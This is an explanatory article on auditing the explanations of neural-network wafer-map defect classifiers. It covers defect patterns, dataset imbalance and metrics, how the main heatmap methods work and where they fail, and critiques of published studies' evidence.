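# Explainability audits of wafer-map defect classifiers in semiconductor manufacturing

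## What is a wafer map, and why check the classifier that reads it?

A wafer map is a grid that shows which chips on a silicon wafer passed their electrical test and which failed. The failed chips often form a recognisable shape, such as a ring or a line, which engineers use to help work out which manufacturing step went wrong. Chip makers and researchers now train neural networks to name the shape. These networks don't give reasons for their labels, so developers often add a heatmap, an image that marks the parts of the map that supposedly mattered most. An explainability audit tests whether the heatmap matches what the network responds to, and whether the network relies on evidence that an engineer would accept.

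### From silicon disc to grid

A wafer is a disc of silicon on which a factory makes many chips at once, and a die is one chip on that disc. Wafers move through the factory together in lots, typically of 25, so a single faulty machine can leave similar marks on several wafers in the same lot.

*Efficient Convolutional Neural Networks for Semiconductor Wafer Bin Map Classification* (Shin and Yoo, 2023) describes where the map comes from. In the front end of production, which takes more than two months, machines build up the circuits by repeating steps such as oxidation, photolithography (printing the circuit with light), etching and ion implantation. Wafer test follows, before the wafer is cut into chips. Fine probes touch the metal pads of each die, and test equipment determines from the measured signals whether the die works. The share of working dies is the yield, a key measure of a factory's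 productivity. Inspectors also check wafers during the front end, but only samples, whereas the electrical test covers every wafer. Because the electrical test comes late, a faulty machine may have been processing other lots for weeks by the time a pattern shows up on a map.

The usual coding of a wafer map has three values: 0 for background (no die), 1 for a die that passed and 2 for a die that failed. Here is an invented map, much smaller than a real one:

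```
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0
0 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 0
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2
1 1 2 1 1 1 1 1 2
1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 2
0 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 0
0 1 1 1 1 1 1 2 0
0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0
```

This wafer map has 61 dies, of which 54 passed, so the yield is 89%. Six of the seven failures follow the right-hand rim, and the seventh is isolated. The layout is the arrangement of the dies, regardless of which ones failed. It depends on the size of the chip, so it changes from product to product. *WM-Graph* (Yang, Zeng and Wang, 2024) reports that a common size in real data is 27 by 25 cells with 518 dies.

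A wafer map shows electrical test results, with one pixel per die, and contains no image of physical damage. A "scratch" on the map is a line of dies that failed the test, from which somebody has inferred a physical scratch. Surface inspection, the subject of *PWDD-Net* (2026), looks for individual scratches, particles and etching faults that measure from under a micron to a few microns. *SePArate* (2026) works partly at a scale between these, with maps of memory chips in which each pixel is a single memory cell.

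### Eight patterns and their suspected causes

Most research sorts wafer maps into the eight defect patterns of WM-811K, a public collection that Wu, Jang and Chen built from production data (*Wafer map failure pattern recognition and similarity ranking for large-scale data sets*, 2015). A ninth class, "none", covers maps without a pattern. Engineers trace a pattern to its cause by comparing it with the wafer's process history. This works because the pattern is the end result of every step the wafer went through (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, *Wafer map failure pattern classification using geometric transformation-invariant convolutional neural network*, 2023).

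Several papers list typical causes. The table compares the lists in *Bridging Quantum Computing Paradigms toward Semiconductor Yield* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Mixed-Type Wafer Defect Pattern Recognition Based on Light-Weight Neural Network* (Deng and Wang, 2024). Photoresist is the light-sensitive coating used in photolithography, annealing is a heat treatment, and a load lock is the chamber through which wafers enter a vacuum tool.

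| Pattern | Where the failed dies lie | Causes in Kim and colleagues | Causes in Deng and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center | Cluster in the middle | Irregular radio-frequency power, unusual liquid flow | Uneven polishing |
| Donut | Ring around an open middle | Photoresist residue that survives cleaning | Non-uniform surface, equipment handling, hardened polishing pads |
| Edge-Loc | Cluster along part of the rim | Irregular annealing temperature, impurities from a load-lock valve | Uneven grinding, polishing or cleaning |
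| Edge-Ring | Ring along the whole rim | Poor temperature control in rapid heating or cold steps | Uneven grinding, misaligned layers, etching problems |
| Loc | Cluster away from the rim | Valve leaks, weak pumps, vibration | Uneven grinding, polishing or cleaning |
| Scratch | Connected line | Damage from transfer robots, handling or polishing | Mishandling, hardened polishing pads, clumped particles |
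| Random | Scattered | Abnormal vacuum, gas or fluid eruption | Dust and debris from the clean room |
| Near-full | Almost everywhere | Photoresist rupture during ion implantation | Several defects at once |

The lists agree well on Scratch but on little else. For Center, the 2023 article *Wafer defect recognition method based on multi-scale feature fusion* adds a third possible cause, thin-film deposition. For Random and Near-full, *Contrastive Learning with Global and Local Representation for Mixed-Type Wafer Defect Recognition* (2025) expresses doubt that either pattern indicates a specific cause. Factories run different processes, which may explain some of the disagreement. The name of a pattern narrows the search for a cause but doesn't identify a machine, and a factory would need a table of causes drawn from its own records.

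### Mistaking Edge-Loc for Scratch

Kim and colleagues use the Edge-Loc and Scratch patterns to show how a wrong label can cause harm. The two can look alike, since both may appear as an elongated group of failed dies near the rim. Their table attributes Edge-Loc to heat treatment or a load-lock valve, and Scratch to mechanical contact. Suppose the classifier calls an Edge-Loc map a Scratch. Engineers who trust the label will inspect the polishing machine or the alignment of the transfer robot and find nothing. Meanwhile, the annealing furnace keeps drifting or the valve keeps shedding impurities, and the next lots suffer the same damage. This lowers yield and, in chips for safety-critical products, may have more serious consequences.

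This argument rests on the table of causes, not on a real misdiagnosis that Kim and colleagues followed through a factory. They did measure the confusion between Edge-Loc and Scratch maps. They trained one image-processing network and attached different final stages to it, some of them simulated quantum circuits. With the weakest type of circuit, a representative model labelled 421 of 519 Edge-Loc maps (81%) as Scratch. That figure is weak evidence about classifiers in use, because an ordinary final stage on the same network design recognised 83% of the Edge-Loc maps. Together, the two results show that the patterns are separable in principle, and that a classifier can still fail to distinguish them while learning easier classes, such as rings, well.

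The causes may also not divide so cleanly. Nath (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Semiconductor Wafer Map Defect Detection with Image Transformer*, attributes Edge-Loc to edge-processing problems or handling damage, while Deng and Wang include uneven polishing among its causes. If Deng and Wang are right for a given factory, checking the polishing machine would be useful there. The example is best read as a typical risk whose size depends on the local process.

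An edge pattern and a scratch can both touch the wafer's rim. In *Zero-Shot Multi-Class Wafer Map Classification with Rule-Ordered Prompts*, Cao and Tao (2026) wrote rules for a general-purpose AI model to tell them apart. The failed dies in an edge pattern must follow the rim, not just touch it. A scratch can lie anywhere, but an arc whose main direction follows the rim does not count as one. By these rules, the invented map above is Edge-Loc, though its three failures in a vertical row would look like a short scratch to anyone who ignored the curve of the wafer around them.

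### WM-811K and the trouble with accuracy

WM-811K contains 811,457 wafer maps. Experts labelled 172,950 of them and left the other 638,507 unreviewed. About 85% of the labelled maps carry the label "none". Tolani (2026) explains in *Hidden Clues in WM-811K* that a "none" map may contain failed dies, but they form no systematic pattern.

The remaining 25,519 labelled maps are divided very unevenly. *Deep learning driven silicon wafer defect segmentation and classification* (Ingle, Shahade and colleagues, 2025) reports 9,680 Edge-Ring maps, 5,189 Edge-Loc, 4,294 Center, 3,593 Loc, 1,193 Scratch, 866 Random, 555 Donut and 149 Near-full. Each map has one label, so the collection has no classes for combined patterns. For those, researchers use MixedWM38, which has 38,015 maps in 38 classes: one normal, eight with a single pattern and 29 with two, three or four patterns.

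Accuracy, the share of maps that get the right label, is a poor summary of performance on WM-811K. A classifier that labels every map "none" is right on 147,431 of 172,950 maps, an accuracy of 85.2%, but never finds a defect pattern.

Researchers therefore prefer macro-F1, which starts from two quantities for each class. Precision is the share of maps given a label that deserve it. Recall is the share of maps deserving a label that receive it. F1 combines them:

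F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes, so the 149 Near-full maps count as much as the 147,431 "none" maps. The classifier that labels every map "none" has an F1 of 0.92 on "none" and, by convention, 0 on each of the eight patterns, so its macro-F1 is 0.10.

A more realistic worry for engineers is a classifier that is perfect except that it labels every Edge-Loc map as Scratch. It would make 5,189 errors and still have an accuracy of 97.0%. Its F1 would be 0 on Edge-Loc and 0.31 on Scratch, because only 1,193 of the 6,382 maps it labels as Scratch are correct, and its macro-F1 would be 0.81. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, trained four kinds of network on WM-811K, and the best reached an accuracy of 96.2% with a macro-F1 of 0.853. The hypothetical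 classifier has higher accuracy than that network, even though it would send every Edge-Loc investigation to the wrong place.

Macro-F1 can also mislead. It treats all confusions alike, whether or not they lead engineers to a different machine, and there are so few Near-full maps that a handful of errors can move the average. Kim and colleagues therefore advise checking recall for each class, especially for patterns that resemble each other.

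Both scores also assume that the labels are correct, which is only partly true. Chu and Chung (2026), in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support*, note that the creators of WM-811K had trouble labelling maps near the boundary between classes. Some maps labelled Center could pass for Donut or Loc. Yang and colleagues show six consecutive wafers from one lot that look like variations on a single problem. Under the WM-811K definitions, three of them are Loc, two are Donut and the last could be Center or Loc. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would split what may well be one fault into up to three categories.

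### A good score and a new product

A classifier's test score depends on the maps used to test it, and a factory's products and tools change. Cao and Tao list changes in production line, process generation, wafer size and product design as reasons why defect patterns shift and a classifier may need retraining. In their own experiment, they used a fixed AI model, GPT-4o, with the same written rules throughout and no training on wafer maps. It correctly labelled 93.8% of 6,866 maps from MixedWM38 but only 81.3% of 9,000 maps from WM-811K, so the first score alone would have overstated its accuracy on the second collection. Some of the gap may come from WM-811K labels that are hard to reconcile with the shape on the map, so it is not a clean measure of how well the method transfers.

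Testing the classifier on labelled maps from the new product gives better evidence than any heatmap. But a new line has few labelled maps at the start, when a wrong diagnosis may be especially expensive, and rare patterns may not have occurred yet.

It would help to know what the classifier relies on, because two classifiers that score equally well on the old test set might perform differently on the first lot of a new product. One that responds to the direction of the failed dies relative to the rim has a fair chance of working on a new chip size. Another could rely on a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the available data but is not the property the classifier is meant to detect. WM-811K makes shortcuts possible because it contains duplicate maps and layouts that partly predict the label.

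### What an explanation can get right or wrong

An explainer is a method that scores how important each part of an input is to a given classifier output. For the invented map, it would give each of the 81 cells a number, and a heatmap shows those numbers as an image. Suppose the classifier labels the map "Edge-Loc" with a confidence of 0.94, and the heatmap is brightest along the right-hand rim. This heatmap could be good in three different ways.

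Plausibility is how right an explanation looks to a person. If a wafer map shows an arc of failed dies and the heatmap highlights that arc, an engineer may find the explanation plausible. The engineer can judge this from the picture alone, without knowing anything about the classifier.

Localisation is the degree to which the heatmap covers the region an expert marks as the defect. If the expert outlines the six failed dies on the rim, and the heatmap's six brightest cells include five of them plus one neighbour, the overlap is five of the seven cells that appear in either set, or 0.71. WM-811K has no such outlines, so they have to be produced before localisation can be measured on it. Ingle and colleagues generated theirs by computer, filtering isolated failures out of the maps. This takes less work than asking an expert, but the resulting outlines don't reflect an expert's judgement.

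Faithfulness is the degree to which the explanation identifies what drives the classifier's output. Testing it requires an intervention, such as changing the six rim dies from 2 to 1, as if they had passed, and running the classifier again. If its confidence in Edge-Loc drops from 0.94 to 0.10, those dies mattered. If it drops only to 0.90, the classifier was responding mostly to something else, and the heatmap was misleading, however sensible it looked. The result can depend on which replacement values the tester chooses, which is why Jia and colleagues define faithfulness relative to a stated test procedure.

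Wafer maps make it unusually easy to mistake a plausible, well-localised heatmap for a faithful one, because they contain little to highlight besides the failed dies, whereas a photograph of a street contains many things. A program that coloured in every cluster of failed dies would produce plausible, well-localised heatmaps for most maps without using the classifier.

A faithful heatmap can also look wrong. Suppose the classifier has learned that this particular layout usually goes with Edge-Loc. A faithful heatmap might then highlight the empty corners of the grid, where the background meets the outermost dies. It would look absurd and score badly on localisation, but it would be very useful to the engineer because it would expose a classifier that is likely to fail when the layout changes.

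A faithful explanation can still reveal a bad reason, so an explanation audit is a documented set of tests of both whether a classifier's explanations are faithful and whether the classifier relies on acceptable evidence. For the invented map, one test could rearrange the same six failures into a straight line running inwards from the rim. This changes only the direction of the failures and keeps their number and the layout the same. The map is now a Scratch under Cao and Tao's rules, so a classifier that still labels it "Edge-Loc" was not using direction to tell the two classes apart.

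## How do explanation methods produce a reason for a label?

Some explanation methods that researchers apply to wafer maps, such as Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients, use gradients, which measure how much a class score would change if a value in the input or inside the network changed slightly. Attention Rollout uses the weights with which a transformer, a type of neural network, mixes information from different parts of the map. Occlusion, LIME and RISE alter the map and record how the output changes. All of these methods score locations, and none gives the kind of reason an engineer would, such as "the failed dies follow the rim". The meaning of a score depends on how the classifier gets from a map to a label.

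### From wafer map to class scores

Most classifiers need every map to be the same size. Jia and colleagues resize theirs to 64×64 pixels by copying the nearest value, so each pixel is still background, pass or fail. A die on a 27×25 map becomes a block of about 2.4×2.6 pixels, so heatmap pixels no longer match dies one to one.

A convolutional network applies filters, which are small grids of learned weights, to each part of the wafer map. At each position, it multiplies every weight by the value beneath it and adds up the results. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the wafer map resembles the filter. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the steps that usually follow. ReLU(x) = max(x, 0) replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood,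 which shrinks the grid. The next layer applies its own filters to these feature maps and so can respond to larger shapes.

Lee, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Confidence and Interpretability of a CNN-Based Wafer Defect Classification Model*, repeat this sequence three times, with 32, 64 and 128 filters. With the usual pooling, which halves the grid each time, a 64×64 map ends up as 128 feature maps of 8×8 cells. The network strings these 8,192 numbers into a list, and two more layers combine them into a score for each class. Finally, a function called softmax turns the scores into confidences that add up to 1:

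confidence in a class = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

A vision transformer has no such filters and instead treats an image as a sequence of square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that this approach can classify images well. ViT-Tiny, the version Jia and colleagues trained, cuts a 64×64 map into 256 patches of 4×4 pixels. Each patch becomes a token, a list of 192 numbers that also encodes the patch's position. The network adds a class token, which represents no patch.

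Each layer then updates every token with a weighted average of information from all the tokens:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V are three learned transformations of the tokens, and d is the length of each token's entry in Q and K. The softmax part is a table of attention weights, the share that each token contributes to each other token. Each of ViT-Tiny's 12 layers calculates three such tables in parallel, one per head. Each layer also adds its input back to its output (a residual connection) and processes each token separately in a feed-forward step. After the last layer, the network calculates the class scores from the class token alone.

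### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed their explainer for convolutional networks. It reads the feature maps of one layer, usually the last convolutional one. According to XAI Tutorials' *Introduction to Grad-CAM*, that layer has the features most closely tied to the classes but still retains some information about position. The calculation has four steps:

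1. Choose a class and take its score y before softmax. (A confidence can rise just because another class's score has fallen, which would confuse the result.)
2. For each feature map Aₖ, calculate the gradient of y with respect to every cell and average over the Z cells: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps, using these averages as weights, and discard negative values: H = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ).
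4. Enlarge H to the size of the wafer map and rescale it for display.

Suppose a network has only two feature maps in its last layer, each with 2×2 cells, and their weights for Edge-Loc are 0.5 and −0.25:

```
Feature map 1    Feature map 2    Weighted sum    Heatmap
(weight 0.5)     (weight -0.25)

 1   0            0   0            0.5   0         0.5   0
 0   0            0   2            0    -0.5       0     0
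```

In the weighted sum, the upper-left cell counts toward Edge-Loc and the lower-right cell counts against it by the same amount. The heatmap shows only the upper-left cell, so an engineer could not tell from it whether the lower-right cell counted against Edge-Loc or was irrelevant.

Selvaraju and colleagues discard negative values because, in a photograph, these are likely to belong to other objects. When they kept the negative values, the heatmaps sometimes highlighted more than the chosen class. Discarding them makes sense for a photograph of a cat and a dog, but on a wafer map the question is often whether a single group of failures is Edge-Loc or Scratch, and the engineer may need the evidence against Edge-Loc. As a partial remedy, the same paper reverses the sign of the gradients to make a second heatmap. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and only the lower-right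 cell is highlighted.

Even the pair of heatmaps can miss evidence that cancels out within a cell. If the 2 in the second feature map were in the upper-left cell, the sum there would be 0.5 × 1 − 0.25 × 2 = 0, and both heatmaps would be blank. Rescaling can also make a peak of 0.005 look as bright as a peak of 0.5.

Averaging the gradients in step 2 also loses information. A weight of −0.25 could come from four gradients of −0.25, or from one gradient of −1 and three of zero. If the −1 belongs to the upper-right cell, a small change to the 2 in the lower-right cell would not affect the score, yet Grad-CAM still assigns that cell −0.5. Networks that average each feature map over all positions and feed the averages straight into a final linear layer avoid this problem, because each map's gradient is the same in every cell. The network of Lee and colleagues keeps the positions separate, so its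 gradients can vary between cells. This could matter a great deal for wafer maps, because a cluster of failures suggests Edge-Loc at the rim and Loc elsewhere. For the Edge-Loc score, a feature that responds to clusters might have positive gradients near the rim and negative ones further in. If these averaged to nearly zero, the feature would disappear from the heatmap despite being important to the label.

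### Quadrants instead of dies

A Grad-CAM heatmap contains no more detail than the grid it is computed from. Selvaraju and colleagues got 14×14 grids from the networks they used for photographs. Wafer maps are much smaller images, so the grid can become very coarse. The table shows the arithmetic for a 64×64 map of a wafer with 518 dies.

| Shrinkage | Grid | Pixels per cell | Dies per cell, on average |
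|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 16×16 | 4×4 | 2 |
| 8-fold | 8×8 | 8×8 | 8 |
| 16-fold | 4×4 | 16×16 | 32 |
| 32-fold | 2×2 | 32×32 | 130 |

Swin-Tiny, another network that Jia and colleagues trained, goes through all four rows. It is a transformer that calculates attention within small windows and merges neighbouring patches between stages. Its final stage has a 2×2 grid, so a Grad-CAM heatmap from that stage has only four values and can indicate little more than a quadrant of the wafer. Center, Donut and Edge-Ring patterns all extend into every quadrant, so their heatmaps could be identical. Enlarging the grid to 64×64 pixels blends the four values into a smooth blob that looks more precise than it is. The heatmap may not even identify a quadrant reliably, because a cell near the end of a network can respond to dies well outside its nominal area.

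The limit depends on the network's first layers. Developers designed many standard networks for photographs of about 224×224 pixels, so a 32-fold reduction still leaves 7×7 cells. The first layers often shrink the image 4-fold before the main stages begin. Removing this early shrinkage for wafer maps lowers the total reduction to 8-fold and leaves a final grid of 8×8 cells. Early shrinkage can also make the classifier less accurate. When Zeiler and Fergus made the first-layer filters of a photo classifier smaller and moved them in steps of two pixels instead of four, the network retained more information and classified better.

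A Grad-CAM heatmap also depends on the layer used to compute it. In the network of Lee and colleagues, the last convolution produces 16×16 cells before the final pooling step and 8×8 cells after it. Selvaraju and colleagues compared layers and found that earlier ones give finer heatmaps that are less specific to the class. A sharp heatmap from an early layer might trace the failed dies whichever class the user chose. A heatmap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the layer and its grid size.

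### Attention Rollout

The attention weights in a transformer look like a ready-made explanation, but they become hard to interpret after the first few layers. By then, each token contains information from many patches, so a high weight on one token doesn't mean that its original patch mattered. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, developed Attention Rollout to trace the weights back to the input. They worked with text, where the tokens are words. For a network with 12 layers, the calculation is:

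Âₗ = 0.5 Āₗ + 0.5 I

R = Â₁₂ × … × Â₂ × Â₁

Āₗ is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over the heads. I is the identity matrix, which represents the residual connection by giving each token half of its previous content. The class token's row of R contains one number for each patch, and these numbers form the heatmap. ViT-Tiny's 256 patches make a 16×16 grid, with about two dies per cell.

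A map with two patches shows why the multiplication matters. Suppose that in the first layer the right-hand token attends only to the left-hand one, while the other tokens attend only to themselves. In the second layer, the class token attends only to the right-hand token. Using the last layer's attention weights alone would give all the credit to the right-hand patch. Under rollout, the right-hand token is half left and half right after the first layer, and the class token is half itself and half the right-hand token after the second. Each patch therefore gets 0.25, and the class token keeps the remaining 0.5.

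These formulas don't include the class, so the heatmap is the same for Edge-Loc and Scratch and cannot show why the network scored one higher than the other. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a different explainer for transformers, notes that rollout disregards the output distribution. Attention weights are also never negative, so a patch that lowered the Edge-Loc score can be as bright as one that raised it.

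Rollout also leaves out much of the network's computation. It ignores the feed-forward steps and the content that the attention weights multiply, and it assumes that the residual connection always supplies half of the result. Abnar and Zuidema themselves warn about these simplifications. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses "influence" to mean only propagation through the rollout calculation, not the exact changes in the network's internal states. Rollout also simplifies by averaging the heads, whereas *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to give some heads more weight than others.

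The method also needs a class token, or something similar, and attention across the whole map. Swin-Tiny is a transformer but has neither, so Jia and colleagues paired it with Grad-CAM.

### Integrated Gradients

A gradient measures only the effect of small changes, so it can make an important input look irrelevant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output depends only on x. A classifier that is very confident about an Edge-Loc map may be on a similar plateau, where changing any die slightly makes no difference.

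Their solution is to average the gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that represents the absence of evidence, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. Each pixel i receives:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output for the chosen class. A program approximates the integral by averaging over evenly spaced steps. The scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. Suppose, as before, that changing the invented map's six rim failures to passes lowers the confidence in Edge-Loc from 0.94 to 0.10. With the changed map as the baseline, the scores must add up to 0.84. If the sum is noticeably off, the user needs more steps.

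Choosing a baseline is harder for wafer maps than for photographs. The usual baseline for photographs is a black image, in which every pixel is zero. Wafer maps usually code background as zero, so a black image represents a wafer with no dies. Zhuo and Ge (2024) point out in *IG²* that black pixels then receive no score even if they contribute to the output, because xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero. If a classifier identified Edge-Loc from the empty corners of the layout, the heatmap could therefore never highlight those corners. If the baseline is instead a wafer on which every die has passed, only the failed dies differ from it, so only they can receive a score, and the heatmap will look sensible however the classifier works.

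The straight path also passes through inputs that are not valid wafer maps. Halfway between a black image and a wafer map, each failed die has a value of 1, which means "pass", and each passing die has a value of 0.5, which has no meaning. The network's gradients on these inputs count as much as its gradients near the real map. Zhuo and Ge address both problems by replacing the straight path. They pick a reference map from another class, such as a normal wafer, and adjust the original map step by step until the network's internal representation of it resembles that of the reference. The adjusted maps form the new path, and the last one becomes the baseline.

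Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their method, Integrated Gradients, doesn't reveal interactions between inputs or the logic that the network applies to them. Their example is the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to x₁, while a related method, Shapley-Shubik, divides it equally between x₁ and x₂. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Interactions are central to wafer maps because an arc depends on how dies are positioned relative to one another. High scores for six dies show that those dies mattered, but not whether their alignment with the rim did.

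### Occlusion, LIME and RISE

Occlusion, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs, so a factory can use them on a classifier whose supplier keeps its internals secret.

Occlusion is the simplest. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply. The score of a region is the size of the fall:

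score of region = F(original map) − F(map with the region covered)

The colour of the square used to cover part of a wafer map affects what is being tested. Mid-grey is halfway between 0 and 2, the value for a passing die, so a grey square replaces any failures beneath it with passing dies and tests whether those failures affect the label. A black square also removes the failures, but it changes the wafer's layout by leaving a hole where there were dies.

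Covering one region at a time can miss evidence of which the classifier has more than enough. Suppose the invented map's arc consists of an upper and a lower group of three failures, and either group is nearly sufficient for the label:

| Upper three dies | Lower three dies | Confidence in Edge-Loc |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fail | 0.94 |
| Fail | Pass | 0.90 |
| Pass | Fail | 0.90 |
| Pass | Pass | 0.10 |

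Covering either group lowers the confidence by only 0.04, so both look unimportant, but a square covering the whole arc would lower it by 0.84.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, covers several regions at once. It divides the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels, and makes many copies with a random selection of them greyed out. It then fits a simple linear model g, which gives each superpixel a weight, to the classifier's outputs on these copies. The fit minimises:

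Σ π(z) [F(z) − g(z)]²

Here z is an altered copy, and π(z) is larger for copies closer to the original. To keep the explanation readable, LIME also limits the number of superpixels with nonzero weights. If the two groups of failures are superpixels, and all four rows of the table count equally, each group gets a weight of 0.42, which reflects its importance better than 0.04. But the linear model, with its constant term of 0.29, predicts a confidence of 1.13 for the original map, which is impossible. A sum of separate contributions can't express that either group alone is enough. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits and showing the result to the user, which would expose this kind of error.

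LIME can't detect anything that the superpixels don't capture. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of superpixels can explain. A wafer-map classifier that responded to the total number of failures would be similarly hard to explain. Thin scratches may also share a superpixel with the passing dies beside them. The LIME software expects colour images, so Lee and colleagues copied each greyscale map into three colour channels before dividing it with a standard superpixel algorithm. LIME fits its weights to randomly altered copies of the map, so a second run can produce different weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the uncertainty in this fitting process.

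RISE does without superpixels. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, start with small grids of random zeros and ones, enlarge them smoothly to the size of the image and shift each by a random amount. Multiplying the image by one of these masks dims some areas and leaves others visible. After running the classifier on N masked images, they give each pixel i the score:

S(i) = [1 / (N × E[M])] × Σₙ F(x ⊙ Mₙ) × Mₙ(i)

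Mₙ is the nth mask, ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and E[M] is the average mask value. A pixel's score is the average confidence when that pixel is visible. In the example with the two groups of failures, each group scores 0.92, the average of 0.94 and 0.90. The isolated seventh failure, if it has no effect, scores 0.71, the average of all four rows. Because an irrelevant die can have a high RISE score, only the differences between locations are informative, and a single score doesn't measure a die's contribution.

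Petsiuk and colleagues report that their heatmaps are sometimes noisy, since a few thousand masks are a small sample of the possible ones. On wafer maps, masking can also change what a die represents, because 0 means background, 1 a passing die and 2 a failed die. The enlarged masks contain fractions, and multiplying a failed die's 2 by 0.5 gives 1, a passing die. Multiplying by 0 turns any die into background. A single mask therefore changes some failed dies to passing ones and removes other dies, and the heatmap combines both effects.

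### The price of a heatmap

The amount of computation an explainer needs depends mainly on how often it runs the classifier. A forward pass calculates the output for one map, and a backward pass calculates gradients. The figure for occlusion is based on a 64×64 map and an 8×8 square that moves four pixels at a time.

| Explainer | Work for one heatmap |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1 forward pass and part of a backward pass |
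| Attention Rollout | 1 forward pass and some matrix multiplication |
| Integrated Gradients | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Occlusion | 225 forward passes, plus 1 for the original map |
| LIME | About 1,000 forward passes |
| RISE | 4,000 to 8,000 forward passes |

The range for Integrated Gradients is what Sundararajan and colleagues usually needed to get within 5% of the exact integral. The figures for LIME and RISE are the settings that Petsiuk and colleagues used on photographs. Jia and colleagues also used 4,000 masks for RISE on wafer maps.

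*Explainable AI for Visual Inspection* (2025), a review of 75 industrial and medical studies, concludes that gradient-based methods are fast enough for near real-time inspection but give coarse explanations. Methods that alter the input give more detail, but they require more computation and are less robust. Computing time was once a serious obstacle. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues needed about ten minutes to explain one prediction of a large photo classifier with LIME.

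Speed is a weak reason to choose Grad-CAM over slower explainers for wafer maps, because the classifiers can be small. Lee and colleagues' classifier takes 0.067 milliseconds per map, so the 4,000 runs for one RISE heatmap would take about 0.27 seconds. Heatmaps for all 25,519 WM-811K maps with a labelled defect pattern would take about two hours. With the larger ResNet they tested for comparison, which takes 0.285 milliseconds per map, each heatmap would take about a second and the full set about eight hours. A wafer takes months to produce, so waiting a second for its heatmap makes no practical difference.

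## What have wafer-map studies shown with their heatmaps?

Most wafer-map studies that include heatmaps show a few examples and base their conclusions on how those examples look. A few studies score the heatmaps against pixels marked as the defect. Neither approach establishes that the heatmaps are faithful to the classifier.

### Nine maps and an accuracy of 99.88%

Khatun, Al Farid and colleagues (2026), in *CBAM-enhanced lightweight CNN for wafer map defect classification*, trained a small convolutional network to sort maps into the nine WM-811K classes. They kept only maps with an original grid of 26×26, which left 14,366 of the 172,950 labelled maps. Of these, 13,489 are labelled "none" and only one is labelled Donut. To balance the classes, they generated about 2,000 synthetic maps for each defect pattern by adding noise to compressed versions of real maps, and discarded 11,000 "none"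 maps. They reported a test accuracy of 99.88%.

The team split the data by wafer into 70% training, 10% validation and 20% test, so wafers from the same lot could end up in both the training and test sets. The article states that the test set contains only real, unaltered maps, but this conflicts with its own numbers. It reports perfect precision and recall on Donut, yet the team needed the only real Donut in the training set to generate synthetic ones, which would have left none in the test set. The table of training data also starts from all 14,366 maps instead of 70% of them. Most likely, synthetic variants of the training maps got into the test set, in which case the accuracy is weak evidence of how well the classifier handles new wafers. The headline accuracy also doesn't fit the reported recalls, which average 99.0% across the nine classes with 98% on "none", whether the test set was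 balanced or unbalanced.

The evidence about explanations is a single figure that shows one wafer map per class next to its Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients heatmaps. The team doesn't explain how it chose the nine maps. It also describes occlusion results, and argues that because the three methods agree, the classifier must rely on the shapes a human inspector would use and not on "spurious background cues".

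Nine maps are too few to support this. If one heatmap in five were misleading, nine randomly chosen heatmaps would still all look fine 13% of the time, and a hand-picked set could look fine at almost any error rate. Occlusion is the most informative of the three explainers here because it records how the classifier responds to a change. But covering failed dies can't rule out background cues, which would require changing the layout while keeping the failures the same. Khatun and colleagues mention more direct checks, including insertion and deletion curves and a test that randomises the network's parameters. They report that these "exhibited the expected behavior" but give no numbers.

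The 2023 article *Wafer defect recognition method based on multi-scale feature fusion* shows Grad-CAM heatmaps for eight wafers and concludes that its network captures the features of each pattern and ignores noise.

### Two explainers that agree

Lee and colleagues measured something about their heatmaps. Their network sorts maps into six defect classes and reached a test accuracy of 97.8%. They split the data into training and test sets with a standard function but don't give the sizes. The article shows heatmaps for about half a dozen maps and doesn't say how they were chosen. The network misclassified several of these maps, which makes the examples more useful than a set of only correct classifications.

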